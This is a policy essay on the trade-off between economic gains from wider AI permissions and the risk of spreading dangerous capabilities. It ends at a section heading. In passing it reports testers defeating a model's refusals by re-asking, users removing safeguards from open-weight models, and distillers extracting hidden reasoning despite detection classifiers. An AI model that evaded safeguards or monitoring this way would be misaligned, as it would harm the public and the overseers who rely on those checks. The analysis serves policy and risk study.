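# Economic growth against AI monitoring: the diffusion risk of wider AI permissions

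## What AI permissions are and what they trade off

An AI permission is what a government or developer allows a user to do with AI. It specifies which model or chips the user may have, in what form, for which tasks, and how much the system may do without asking for approval. Wider permissions let more firms use capable systems, which can raise output. They also give more people access to those systems' dangerous capabilities, such as help with breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen, and can make it harder to monitor what those people do. Diffusion risk is the expected harm from wider permissions spreading a dangerous capability to actors who cannot be trusted with it.

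Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, distinguish two decisions: how capable a system may become, and who may obtain a given capability on what terms. Most public debate about permission is over whether AI should be "open" or "closed", a question they say conflates the two. The decision about terms has several parts, and whoever grants a permission can widen one without changing the others.

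### What a permission specifies

Toh and Jain, writing for the SAFE AI Foundation, propose permissions that depend on who the user is. Anyone could use simple teaching systems anonymously, businesses and researchers who want more capability would have to register and identify themselves, and only vetted organizations could use the strongest systems, with every use recorded. But the number of people permitted to use a model can differ a lot from the number who are able to. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release (whether a developer makes a model available) from access (whether people have the money, hardware and skill to use it). Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but the processors needed to run it cost $200,000 or more, not counting servers, according to the paper. By contrast, smaller models trained to imitate a large one can run on a personal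 computer, and a simple chat window lets people with no technical training, including malicious people, use a model.

Permissions can also vary by model. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and regulators have mostly identified such models by compute, the computing power used to train them. Toh and Jain note that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 arithmetic operations of training, and that a 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26. They consider compute a coarse guide, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount, and would rather rely on direct tests for dangerous capabilities.

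The form of access matters most for monitoring, which is the ability of a developer, auditor or government to see how people use AI, detect misuse and intervene. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels, from a model that outsiders cannot use to one whose weights, training data and code anyone may download and use without restriction. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. At three of the levels in between, users reach a model through an app, send it requests from their own software, or adjust it to their needs through the provider's service. Here, hosted access means all three, although Bengio and colleagues use the term only for apps. The model stays on computers that the provider controls, so the provider can log and limit use, update safeguards and close accounts.

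With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for download and loses those powers over every copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set downloadable models apart: broader access, more customization, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, no way to rescind access, and no way to monitor or moderate use. These properties occur together, so running a model locally lets a hospital keep patient records private but also lets a criminal avoid monitoring. Developers can also stage access, giving selected users a model before everyone else.

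A permission may also limit the tasks a model is used for. Developers write such limits into licences and terms of use, but how easily they can be enforced depends on the form of access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites Meta's open-weight models, which military users allegedly adopted although the licence prohibited it. A host can cut off a customer it finds breaking its terms, whereas a developer that has published its weights may not learn of a breach and would have to go to court to enforce the licence.

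The last part is how far a system may act on its own. Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. Toh and Jain grade this freedom in five levels:

- Level 0: the system only responds to prompts.
- Level 1: it uses tools within a single exchange, and a person confirms each use.
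- Level 2: it carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints.
- Level 3: it works for extended periods with delegated authority over actions in the outside world.
- Level 4: it can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment.

Under this scheme, autonomy levels 3 and 4 push a system toward the strictest access tier even when its capability alone would place it lower, because autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse or malfunction. For example, a firm that starts letting a model send payments without approval has widened the model's permissions, although neither the model nor the user has changed.

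### Who grants it

Developers first choose how to release a system, write the terms of use and decide which customers to serve. An employer then decides which of the available systems its staff may use, which company files and accounts an agent can reach, and which actions need a person's approval. Governments set the outer limits through export controls on chips, rules on the release of models and duties on developers. With hosted access, all of these limits apply together, so the strictest one determines what is allowed. For example, a bank whose provider allows autonomous agents can still require a human signature on every transfer.

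A developer's access controls stop working once a user has downloaded an open-weight model, because the user needs nothing further from the developer. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), identity checks and usage monitoring then fall to the platforms that distribute models and the firms that deploy them. Distribution platforms can refuse to host a model, but Bengio and colleagues point out that motivated actors can still get copies that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

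People also disagree about who should decide. Toh and Jain compare three arrangements. Developers can classify their own systems, which is fast but leaves nobody to verify the result. Legislators can write thresholds into law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third, having an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify each system's tier. They argue that existing rules mostly cover what developers should do as capability rises, not who downstream may have that capability.

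### Two meanings of "diffusion"

Economists use "diffusion" for the spread of a technology through an economy. In testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that a state's capacity for diffusion can predict its long-term growth better than its capacity for innovation can. An invention adds little to productivity until many firms use it. "Adoption" is a clearer word for the uptake of AI by firms and workers for legitimate production.

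Security officials often use "diffusion" to mean something else. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) described the Biden administration's rule on AI chip exports, widely known as the diffusion rule, as a compromise between commercial reach and control. It linked control to officials' worry about the "proliferation" of powerful AI systems, which favoured preventing the "broad diffusion" of cutting-edge technology beyond trusted allies and partners. The better term for this danger is proliferation, which means the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who are not trusted with it.

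The two senses got mixed up when the Trump administration dropped the rule. Reuters reported from Riyadh in May 2025 that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, complained that the rule "restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology all over the world". Sacks used the two words as synonyms and evidently meant sales and market share, but if proliferation means the spread of dangerous capabilities, restricting it was the purpose of the rule. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations treated the words as opposites, describing a move away from the Cold War principle of non-proliferation toward the diffusion of US technology. CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025) uses diffusion in a third sense, to mean the spread of the chips themselves, whoever ends up using them and for whatever purpose.

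The same act often causes both adoption and proliferation, so better vocabulary would not solve the problem. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, calls AI "omni-use" because one model can plan deliveries or help design a weapon depending on the prompt, so a user can move from beneficial to harmful work within a conversation. He also observes that low-cost adoption is a key reason AI is so promising, and that the same low cost makes the standard ways of restricting access to a dangerous technology ineffective. A government can't simply approve the adoption and refuse the proliferation, but it can change the mix of the two by choosing who gets a capability and on what terms.

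### Three quantities in one decision

Widening AI permissions can have at least three effects. Economic output can rise because more firms use better systems on more tasks. The number of actors with a dangerous capability can also rise. Monitoring can prevent a smaller share of harm because reviewers have more accounts to watch, the new terms require less identification, or the model no longer runs on the provider's computers.

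A simple formula shows how the two costs combine. Let N be the number of actors who hold the capability, h the harm each would do on average if nobody watched, and m the share of that harm that monitoring prevents. Then:

expected harm = N × h × (1 − m)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 actors have access to a capability through a hosted model, and that monitoring prevents 90% of the harm they would otherwise cause. If h is the expected harm per actor without monitoring, total expected harm is 100 × h × 0.1, or 10h. If the developer then relaxes its conditions, so that the number of actors rises to 300 and monitoring prevents only 70% of the harm, the total rises to 300 × h × 0.3, or 90h. The change is worthwhile only if the added output is worth more than 80h.

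Together, the two changes add more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Tripling the number of holders with unchanged monitoring would have raised harm from 10h to 30h, and so would weakening the monitoring with the original 100 holders. An official who estimated each change separately and added the results would expect 40h of extra harm. But each change triples the harm, so together they raise it ninefold to 90h, an increase of 80h. The other 40h arises because the developer watches the 200 newcomers less closely than it used to watch the original 100.

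Harm depends on 1 − m, the share that gets through. A fall in monitoring from 90% to 70% triples that share, and so does a fall from 99% to 97%. The better the monitoring was to begin with, the more a small loss multiplies the share that gets through.

This way of organizing the problem leaves a good deal out. The average h covers holders who differ greatly. If the 200 newcomers are dentists' offices, they probably add almost nothing, but if the original 100 had passed a strict vetting, the newcomers could be worse than average. People who intend harm also tend to look for an unmonitored channel, a route to the capability on which no one can observe use or intervene, so the share of all use that a provider monitors is a poor basis for estimating m. And some newcomers may already have had an adequate substitute in another model. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the harm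 that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. On that measure, only the additional holders count. They warn, however, that small marginal increases can compound over successive releases into a substantial total, even if each one looked acceptable when it was approved.

The value of h is the weakest point in any real application. In the example, the added output must exceed $80 million if h is $1 million and $80 billion if h is $1 billion, so people who agree on everything except h can still reach opposite conclusions.

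### The objection that safety need not slow growth

In *Radical Optionality*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in April 2026, Winter and Bullock argue that making AI development safer does not necessarily slow it down. They think governments should avoid overregulation for now and spend heavily on the capacity to regulate competently later. They want companies to report safety information to a government office, publish their safety policies and submit to audits. They also want legal protection for employees who report dangers, better security for model weights, more government testing of models, and the hiring of people who understand the technology. They argue that taxpayers would pay for these measures and that innovation would hardly suffer. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email each every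 few months.

They argue that some policies can reduce expected harm without reducing output. In terms of the formula, these policies can raise m, or stop N from growing, while legitimate users carry on as before. But the post that announced the essay, LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), acknowledges that security and innovation are "sometimes in tension", and Bullock (2026), in a shorter restatement that July, accepts that restrictive regulation would slow innovation. They also don't dispute that wider permission can put a dangerous capability in more hands.

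Their proposals fit that description unevenly. Securing weights against theft probably fits best, because it keeps a capability from thieves and foreign intelligence services and takes nothing away from paying customers. Reporting rules and whistleblower protections work less directly. They give a government access to what a developer knows, but the information prevents no misuse until somebody acts on it, and withdrawing a model or restricting its users would again mean lost output. Winter and Bullock also concede smaller drawbacks, such as exposed trade secrets, frivolous lawsuits and reporting duties that grow onerous. They respond to the worry that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them by saying that elected officials must supervise the agencies, but they admit that they can't rule out abuse.

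They also suggest, more boldly, that growth itself may reduce catastrophic risk, because a richer society with better AI might be more willing and able to prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They call this plausible but don't quantify it. Even so, they accept that preparation may at some point not be enough. If transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) is imminent and grave dangers to the public are appearing, they think substantive regulation could become necessary.

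## How much output wider permission adds

Most published estimates of AI's economic value can't show how much output wider permission adds, because they compare an economy with AI to one without it. A government deciding whether to let firms use a stronger model, or let agents work with fewer approvals, is choosing between two economies that both have AI. It needs to know the difference in output between them, which can be much smaller than AI's total contribution. The same calculation gives both quantities, so it makes sense to estimate the total first.

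### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists often model AI's effect by treating production as a long list of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, adds up the savings with a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. If one part of the economy becomes more efficient, the gain for the whole economy is roughly that part's weight in GDP times its own gain. For AI:

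gain in productivity ≈ GDP share of the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

Acemoglu builds the first term from two estimates. Tasks that AI could do or speed up account for about 19.9% of GDP, and firms could profitably use AI for about 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of GDP. For the second term, he averages the labour savings from experiments on writing and customer support, which gives 27%. Labour makes up only a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives about 0.66% more output from the same resources after ten years.

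He thinks even this is too high, since the experiments mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research, repeats the point that savings should be harder to get on complex tasks that depend on context.

The weakest input is probably the 23%. It comes from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for their own systems, whereas they can rent a language model by the month. Because the inputs multiply, raising the 23% to 46% would double the final figure to about 1.3%. The theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes. Acemoglu applies it to tasks that already exist, so new products and faster scientific research would add to the figure.

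### What firms have measured

Software development has some of the best evidence on what happens after a firm adopts AI, because developers' tools record nearly everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The measure of output was merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and add to the product.

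He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, so the researchers isolated AI's effect by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave much smaller increases of roughly 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but acknowledge being surer of its direction than its size. They also describe their results as an upper bound for the industry, since the company was unusually keen on AI and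 had many new projects.

A pull request is an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer active a year earlier, when few people could have been using such tools privately. Their basic measure was the commit, a saved set of related changes.

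Developers who used autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, made about 40% more commits. With agents that write code alongside the developer, the cumulative increase was 140%, and with agents that work alone it was 180%. But the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months.

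People may take up new tools when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool seem to increase output. The researchers checked this with Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Some of that increase could be a real benefit of Docker. Even if none of it is, 23% is well below the 109% they estimated for agents that work alongside a developer.

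Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to "weak links". If AI writes code faster but people still have to review it and prepare releases, those steps limit final output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, so more code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, report a much smaller effect. They trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They attributed 29% of new Python functions in the United States to AI and estimate that this use had raised quarterly code output by 3.6%. Their estimate is for the prevailing level of AI use, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured the change for people who adopted a particular tool. Both results can therefore be right, but multiplying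 the effect found by Demirer and colleagues by the number of programmers would probably give far too large a total.

Profits have changed even less than releases. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their employer was scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of all respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025, although 80% thought AI had made them personally more productive. These are opinions collected by a consultancy that advises firms on AI, and the share could stay flat even if profits grew at firms that already had some. Profits can also lag. The company that He and colleagues studied needed ten months to reach its target for pull requests, before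 any of that code could affect its profits.

### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasts for the whole economy vary more than the firm studies do. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to newer studies of which tasks AI can do and how much firms save. It treats a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and projects GDP 1.5% higher by 2035. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or about 2.5% to 6% over a decade. Its higher estimates assume that more firms adopt AI and that AI can do more.

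Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, uses the same formula as Acemoglu but forecasts a 20% rise in US productivity over the next decade, 30 times Acemoglu's figure. Merali allows for models improving, while Acemoglu takes their abilities as given. Merali appears to use a saving of 175% instead of 27%, which multiplies the result by about 6.5. He also appears to leave out the 23% filter for profitable uses, which multiplies it by another 4.3. Together these two choices account for nearly all of the gap.

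I doubt that the larger saving belongs in the formula, since a cost can't fall by more than 100%. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less time for each task, and using 64% as the saving would lower the forecast to about 7%, even without the filter. The difference between measuring extra speed and measuring reduced cost is small for a saving of 5% or 10%, but very large for changes of this size.

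With the same inputs, for GDP to be 8% higher by 2030, AI would have to cut the cost of all the exposed tasks, which make up 19.9% of GDP, by about 40% within four years. Even fully automating those tasks would not raise GDP by 32%. Demirer and colleagues cite a result by the economist Charles Jones that if AI fully automates tasks that account for a given share of spending, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − share), because everything else still takes as much work as before. With a share of 19.9%, the most output could rise is 25%. Their own estimate of how poorly AI's output substitutes for human effort implies an even lower limit.

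Someone who expects more than that must think that AI will take over a much larger part of the economy, or that it will speed up research and so keep raising productivity everywhere. Faster research could matter more than all the savings on existing tasks. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes Jones's argument that weak links affect research too. If some steps are hard to improve, such as a clinical trial that has to run for two years, they limit how fast research can go.

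### The gain from one more step

None of these forecasts gives the value of a change in permission. If a government delays the newest model, firms go on using the previous one and keep most of what AI does for them. The formula needs a different saving and one additional term:

added output ≈ GDP share of the affected tasks × (saving under wider terms − saving under current terms) × share of those tasks where permission is what holds firms back

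Merali's experiment comes close to measuring the term in brackets. He had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do realistic work tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts. Each was randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of 13 models of different ages. Access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81%. Because the base pay per task was fixed, this mostly measures speed. Using a model released one year later reduced the time per task by 8%, which means people worked about 9% faster. On this evidence, having AI at all increased speed roughly nine times as much as having a model one year newer.

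Even the 8% may be too high as a comparison between models. Merali's analysis treats people without AI as though they had a model from November 2022, the start of the timeline, and their slow times could make progress between models look faster than it was. But participants could only use a chat window with few tools, a limitation Merali acknowledges, so the experiment probably understates what newer models add when they can act as agents. He also found that newer models produced better work on their own but that people using them did not, which suggests that users often stopped improving their work once it seemed good enough.

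Suppose, for a rough calculation, that a rule keeps every firm one model-year behind. If firms use AI for tasks worth 4.6% of GDP, as Acemoglu estimates, and labour is a little over half of costs, an 8% saving in labour is worth about 0.2% of output. In a $30 trillion economy, that is $60 billion a year. If firms used AI for all of the exposed tasks, the rule would cost about $250 billion a year. Either figure would fall by half if lack of permission held firms back on only half of the tasks. In the previous section's invented example, wider terms added expected harm of 80h, where h is the unmonitored harm per actor. A gain of $60 billion would justify those terms only if h was below $750 million over the same year.

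The lost output also depends on whether a rule imposes a lag or a freeze. A rule that always keeps firms one year behind makes them about 8% slower for as long as it applies. If a rule fixes the strongest permitted model, the gap grows each year. At Merali's rate, tasks would take 15% less time with the newest model than with the permitted one after two years, and 57% less after ten. The ten-year figure isn't reliable because it extrapolates from only a few years of models, but the two kinds of rule clearly have very different effects, and an estimate for one can't be used for the other.

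### Does the newest model matter, or practice?

Findings from the software studies differ on how much of the gain comes from better models, which affects how much output a restriction would lose. Demirer and colleagues tracked people who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. Its effect on their commits declined and then levelled off under two versions of the underlying model, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a third, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. There was no such rise among people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the gains from agents are growing more because models are improving than because users are learning.

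He and colleagues found that output rose with the amount of AI-written code a developer had accumulated. They also found jumps after each of three model releases, but they found an equally large jump when they tested an invented release date in August 2025. The company's use of AI was rising so steeply that almost any date would have looked like a turning point. They conclude that their data can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more practice.

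If practice matters most, keeping firms on last year's model reduces output little, since their staff go on learning. Denying them any AI for six months would reduce output for longer than six months, because they would then start behind. If the model matters most, delaying the newest release greatly reduces output from the first day. The evidence from Claude Code is more direct but limited. Observations end in late December 2025, about four weeks after the release of Opus 4.5, and Demirer and colleagues found elsewhere that activity often jumps when people try something new and then falls back. They also measured the new model's effect only on commits, and gains in commits shrink considerably by the time software is released.

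In their comparison of whole generations of tools, autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and agents working alongside developers raised them by a further 20%. A rule that allowed autocomplete but prohibited agents would therefore have prevented most of the gain, although the people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 may differ from those who adopted agents in 2025. Letting a model edit files and run commands may therefore be worth more than using a somewhat better model in the same role. But none of these studies follows firms as a government or developer tightens or loosens their access. The firms and individuals studied mostly chose their own tools, and someone who chooses an older tool may not resemble someone who has no alternative.

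### When permission is what holds firms back

Wider permission adds output only where a firm would use AI differently if the rules allowed it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers faced no limit on accounts or usage. Output barely changed when management announced the target, but it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing over the following months. The pooled effect of adoption was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A stronger model might have helped with the old code, but more generous terms for the existing model could not have, because its use was already unrestricted.

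Other firms are limited by cost or by how they organize work. One in five respondents to the McKinsey survey said that operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI. Tinkoff and colleagues classed 6% of the sample as "high performers", who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant. Nearly three quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. The survey can't establish whether redesign produced the profits or successful firms had more money and attention for it. But the pattern fits the evidence from software that access alone achieves little.

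Permission matters more when a model must reach some threshold of ability to be useful for a task at all. Suppose a drug company needs a model to plan a synthesis, and every model it may use gets one step wrong. Permission to use a slightly better model could then raise the value of AI for that task from nothing to a great deal. Merali's 8% is an average over tasks that people could finish with any of the models, or with none, so it doesn't measure this effect. Tasks with such thresholds probably make up a small part of current output, but they may be concentrated in fields such as chemistry and computer security, where governments have the most reason to restrict access. A restriction could therefore do serious economic damage to a few industries even if it appears to have little effect on the economy as a whole.

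Review is a harder case, because the shortage of reviewers results partly from limits on what AI is permitted to do. In the data of Demirer and colleagues, agents that work alone raised the number of pull requests by 72%, but a person still had to approve each one before it became part of the product. An employer could drop that requirement, and the company studied by He and colleagues partly did so. Its pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the company began approving some changes automatically.

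The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measure misses many defects and reveals little about how easy the code will be to maintain. If review is what limits output, letting AI act without approval could raise output more than access to a stronger model would, because it would remove the point at which a person sees what the system has done.

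## How capabilities spread beyond permitted users

Dangerous AI capabilities can spread in six main ways to people whom no developer or government would trust with them. A developer may publish a model's weights, or thieves may steal them. A rival may train a model on another model's answers, and customers may resell their access. Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, and other developers may build a comparable model independently. Diffusion risk includes only the spread that wider permissions cause.

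### Published and stolen weights

Publishing a model's weights makes it available to everyone at once. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that users can then remove the safeguards. Even when left in place, the safeguards may not be much of an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past its refusals by asking again a few times. After testing another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist manipulative prompts.

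Publishing a model's weights permits others to use them, so the developer's decision causes all of this spread, except to people who already had an adequate substitute. But a government can only restrict developers within its reach. A US rule against publishing weights would not have stopped the Chinese company Moonshot from releasing the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Moonshot's licence requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but TechInformed reports that this condition doesn't apply to internal use.

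Capabilities can also spread when thieves steal a model's weights. Letting more customers use a hosted model doesn't give them its weights, so the risk of theft probably depends more on the developer's security and the model's value than on the number of customers. Wider permission increases this risk if the developer has to copy the weights to more data centers or install them on customers' machines, because each site is another place to break into.

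### Distillation and resold access

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a more capable one. The imitator needs only an account to send the stronger model a large number of requests and collect the answers, so it can copy much of the model's capability even if the provider keeps the weights perfectly secure. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models by Chinese distillers and attributed roughly 13 million of them to the company MiniMax. It also reports that a campaign by Alibaba, which came to light in September, involved 151 million exchanges.

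ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by IFP, a US think tank, of how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. The top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to the lag that 80,000 Hours reports for the best Chinese models in *China's AI runs on American chips*. This match doesn't prove that distillation narrowed the gap. ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce, and Chinese developers also benefit from cheaper datasets, published methods and possibly theft. Several leading Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to distillation, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware.

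US developers have begun to make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures, and researchers have already trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

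Agents are harder to protect from imitation than chatbots. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's machine, the customer can see every action, even if the reasoning is hidden, and can check whether the code works. Much of AI's value in software seems to come from letting it act as an agent, but this also gives imitators some of their best training material. *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), from the US policy research institute RAND, argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation.

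Resold access often supplies data for distillation. ChinaTalk describes a gray market of "transfer stations" that resell Claude through overseas proxies, some of which also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Companies can also sometimes get around restrictions legally. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. US export controls on AI did not cover such subsidiaries, so a parent company could get access through one. OpenAI later suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

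Wider permission speeds up both distillation and resale, because it creates more accounts to buy or misuse and makes new models available to imitators sooner. ChinaTalk argues that if US labs held each model back for another six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of fresh material, and the gap between US and Chinese labs might hardly change. Closing a misused account limits further losses but doesn't recover the answers the user has already collected.

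### Staff, methods and independent reproduction

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development. Because there are so few, one who changes employers can take much rare knowledge with them. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work.

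Methods also spread when nobody changes jobs. Researchers read each other's blog posts and talk at parties. ChinaTalk notes that some months after a frontier lab has paid a premium for training data, vendors often sell it widely at a far lower price. Permission to use a finished model has little effect on this kind of spread. A boom in adoption might fund more labs, which would hire away more staff, but that effect would be slow and indirect.

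Independent reproduction depends even less on permission, and reproducing a single method can take little computing capacity. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centers. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer who wants to match a whole frontier model needs far more computing capacity and is easier to detect.

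It is becoming easier to develop dangerous AI capabilities without one large data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, explains that better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous capability requires. Better chips let developers fit the same compute into a smaller building, and training methods that need less communication between machines let them spread the work over many sites. Governments would face these trends even if they never widened AI permissions.

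### Sytsma's framework: falling costs and growing demand

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models how falling costs affect a government trying to keep a capability from untrustworthy actors. Each actor weighs the capability's value to it against the cost of acquiring it. Once a frontier developer has demonstrated the capability, that cost tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, even if none of them has become more hostile and no rule has changed.

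The government tolerates access by some of these actors and has to stop the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 actors would want a capability if it cost $100 million, 100 would want it at $10 million, and 1,000 at $1 million. If the government always tolerates 8 holders, it has to stop 2 actors at the highest cost, 92 at the next, and 992 at the lowest. The first fall in cost makes the number of actors who want the capability 10 times larger, but the number to stop 46 times larger. If stopping each actor costs $1 million a year, the annual bill rises from $2 million to nearly $1 billion over the two falls in cost.

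Controls fail when the government can no longer sustain this burden. Sytsma finds that failure requires three conditions at once, two of which policy can influence, so falling costs alone don't make failure inevitable. One remedy is to invest in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. In the invented example, a check that a few cloud companies could apply to every customer might stay affordable long after individual investigations became too expensive.

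Another remedy is to make the capability more expensive to acquire, for instance through export controls on chips or rules on cloud access. This deters only actors for whom the capability is barely worth its price. A state that values it at $1 billion will pay for it whether it costs $100 million or $500 million, and a petty criminal will not pay either price. Sytsma therefore treats such controls as a way to delay the spread of capabilities, and recommends using the delay to build defenses and control the other inputs an attacker needs. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory equipment and materials, which could remain scarce after the models have become common.

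### How much time a control buys

A simple calculation illustrates how long a cost increase lasts. Suppose the cost of acquiring a capability falls r-fold each year, and controls multiply it by k. After t years, the cost with controls is k/r^t times today's uncontrolled cost. It is back to today's level when r^t equals k, which gives:

time bought = ln(k) / ln(r) years

| Controls multiply the cost by | Time bought if cost falls 3-fold a year | Time bought if cost falls 16-fold a year |
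|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 1.7 years |

Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold increase only doubles the time. Whether costs fall 3-fold or 16-fold a year matters just as much, and the evidence on that rate is poor.

IFP's estimate gives a rough upper bound on r for a developer working alone. If 16 times more compute gives a 13-month lead, frontier progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 13 each year. Some of that progress comes from developers spending more on each new model, which doesn't make an old capability cheaper, so r should be below 13. A developer who distils another model could cut costs faster.

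Estimates of how fast the cost of using AI falls vary widely depending on which models are compared. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. At that rate, the cost would fall about 15-fold in a year. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a rate that would mean a 9,000-fold fall in a year. These prices depend on each company's profit margins, and they reflect the cost of running a model, which can change at a very different rate from the cost of building one.

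There may not be a single r. Scher cites research by Gundlach and colleagues which found that the benefit of several major algorithmic innovations depends on the scale of training, so costs could fall at different rates for a small group and a frontier lab.

The formula also assumes that costs fall smoothly, but they drop sharply in a day when someone publishes a model's weights. An actor who would have had to train a model can then download one and pay only to run it. If a control that raises costs tenfold would delay an actor by 2.1 years, but someone publishes an equivalent model after six months, the actual delay is at most six months, unless the control also delays that publication. For many actors, the lag between closed and open-weight models therefore limits the delay more than k or r does.

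### How far open-weight models lag

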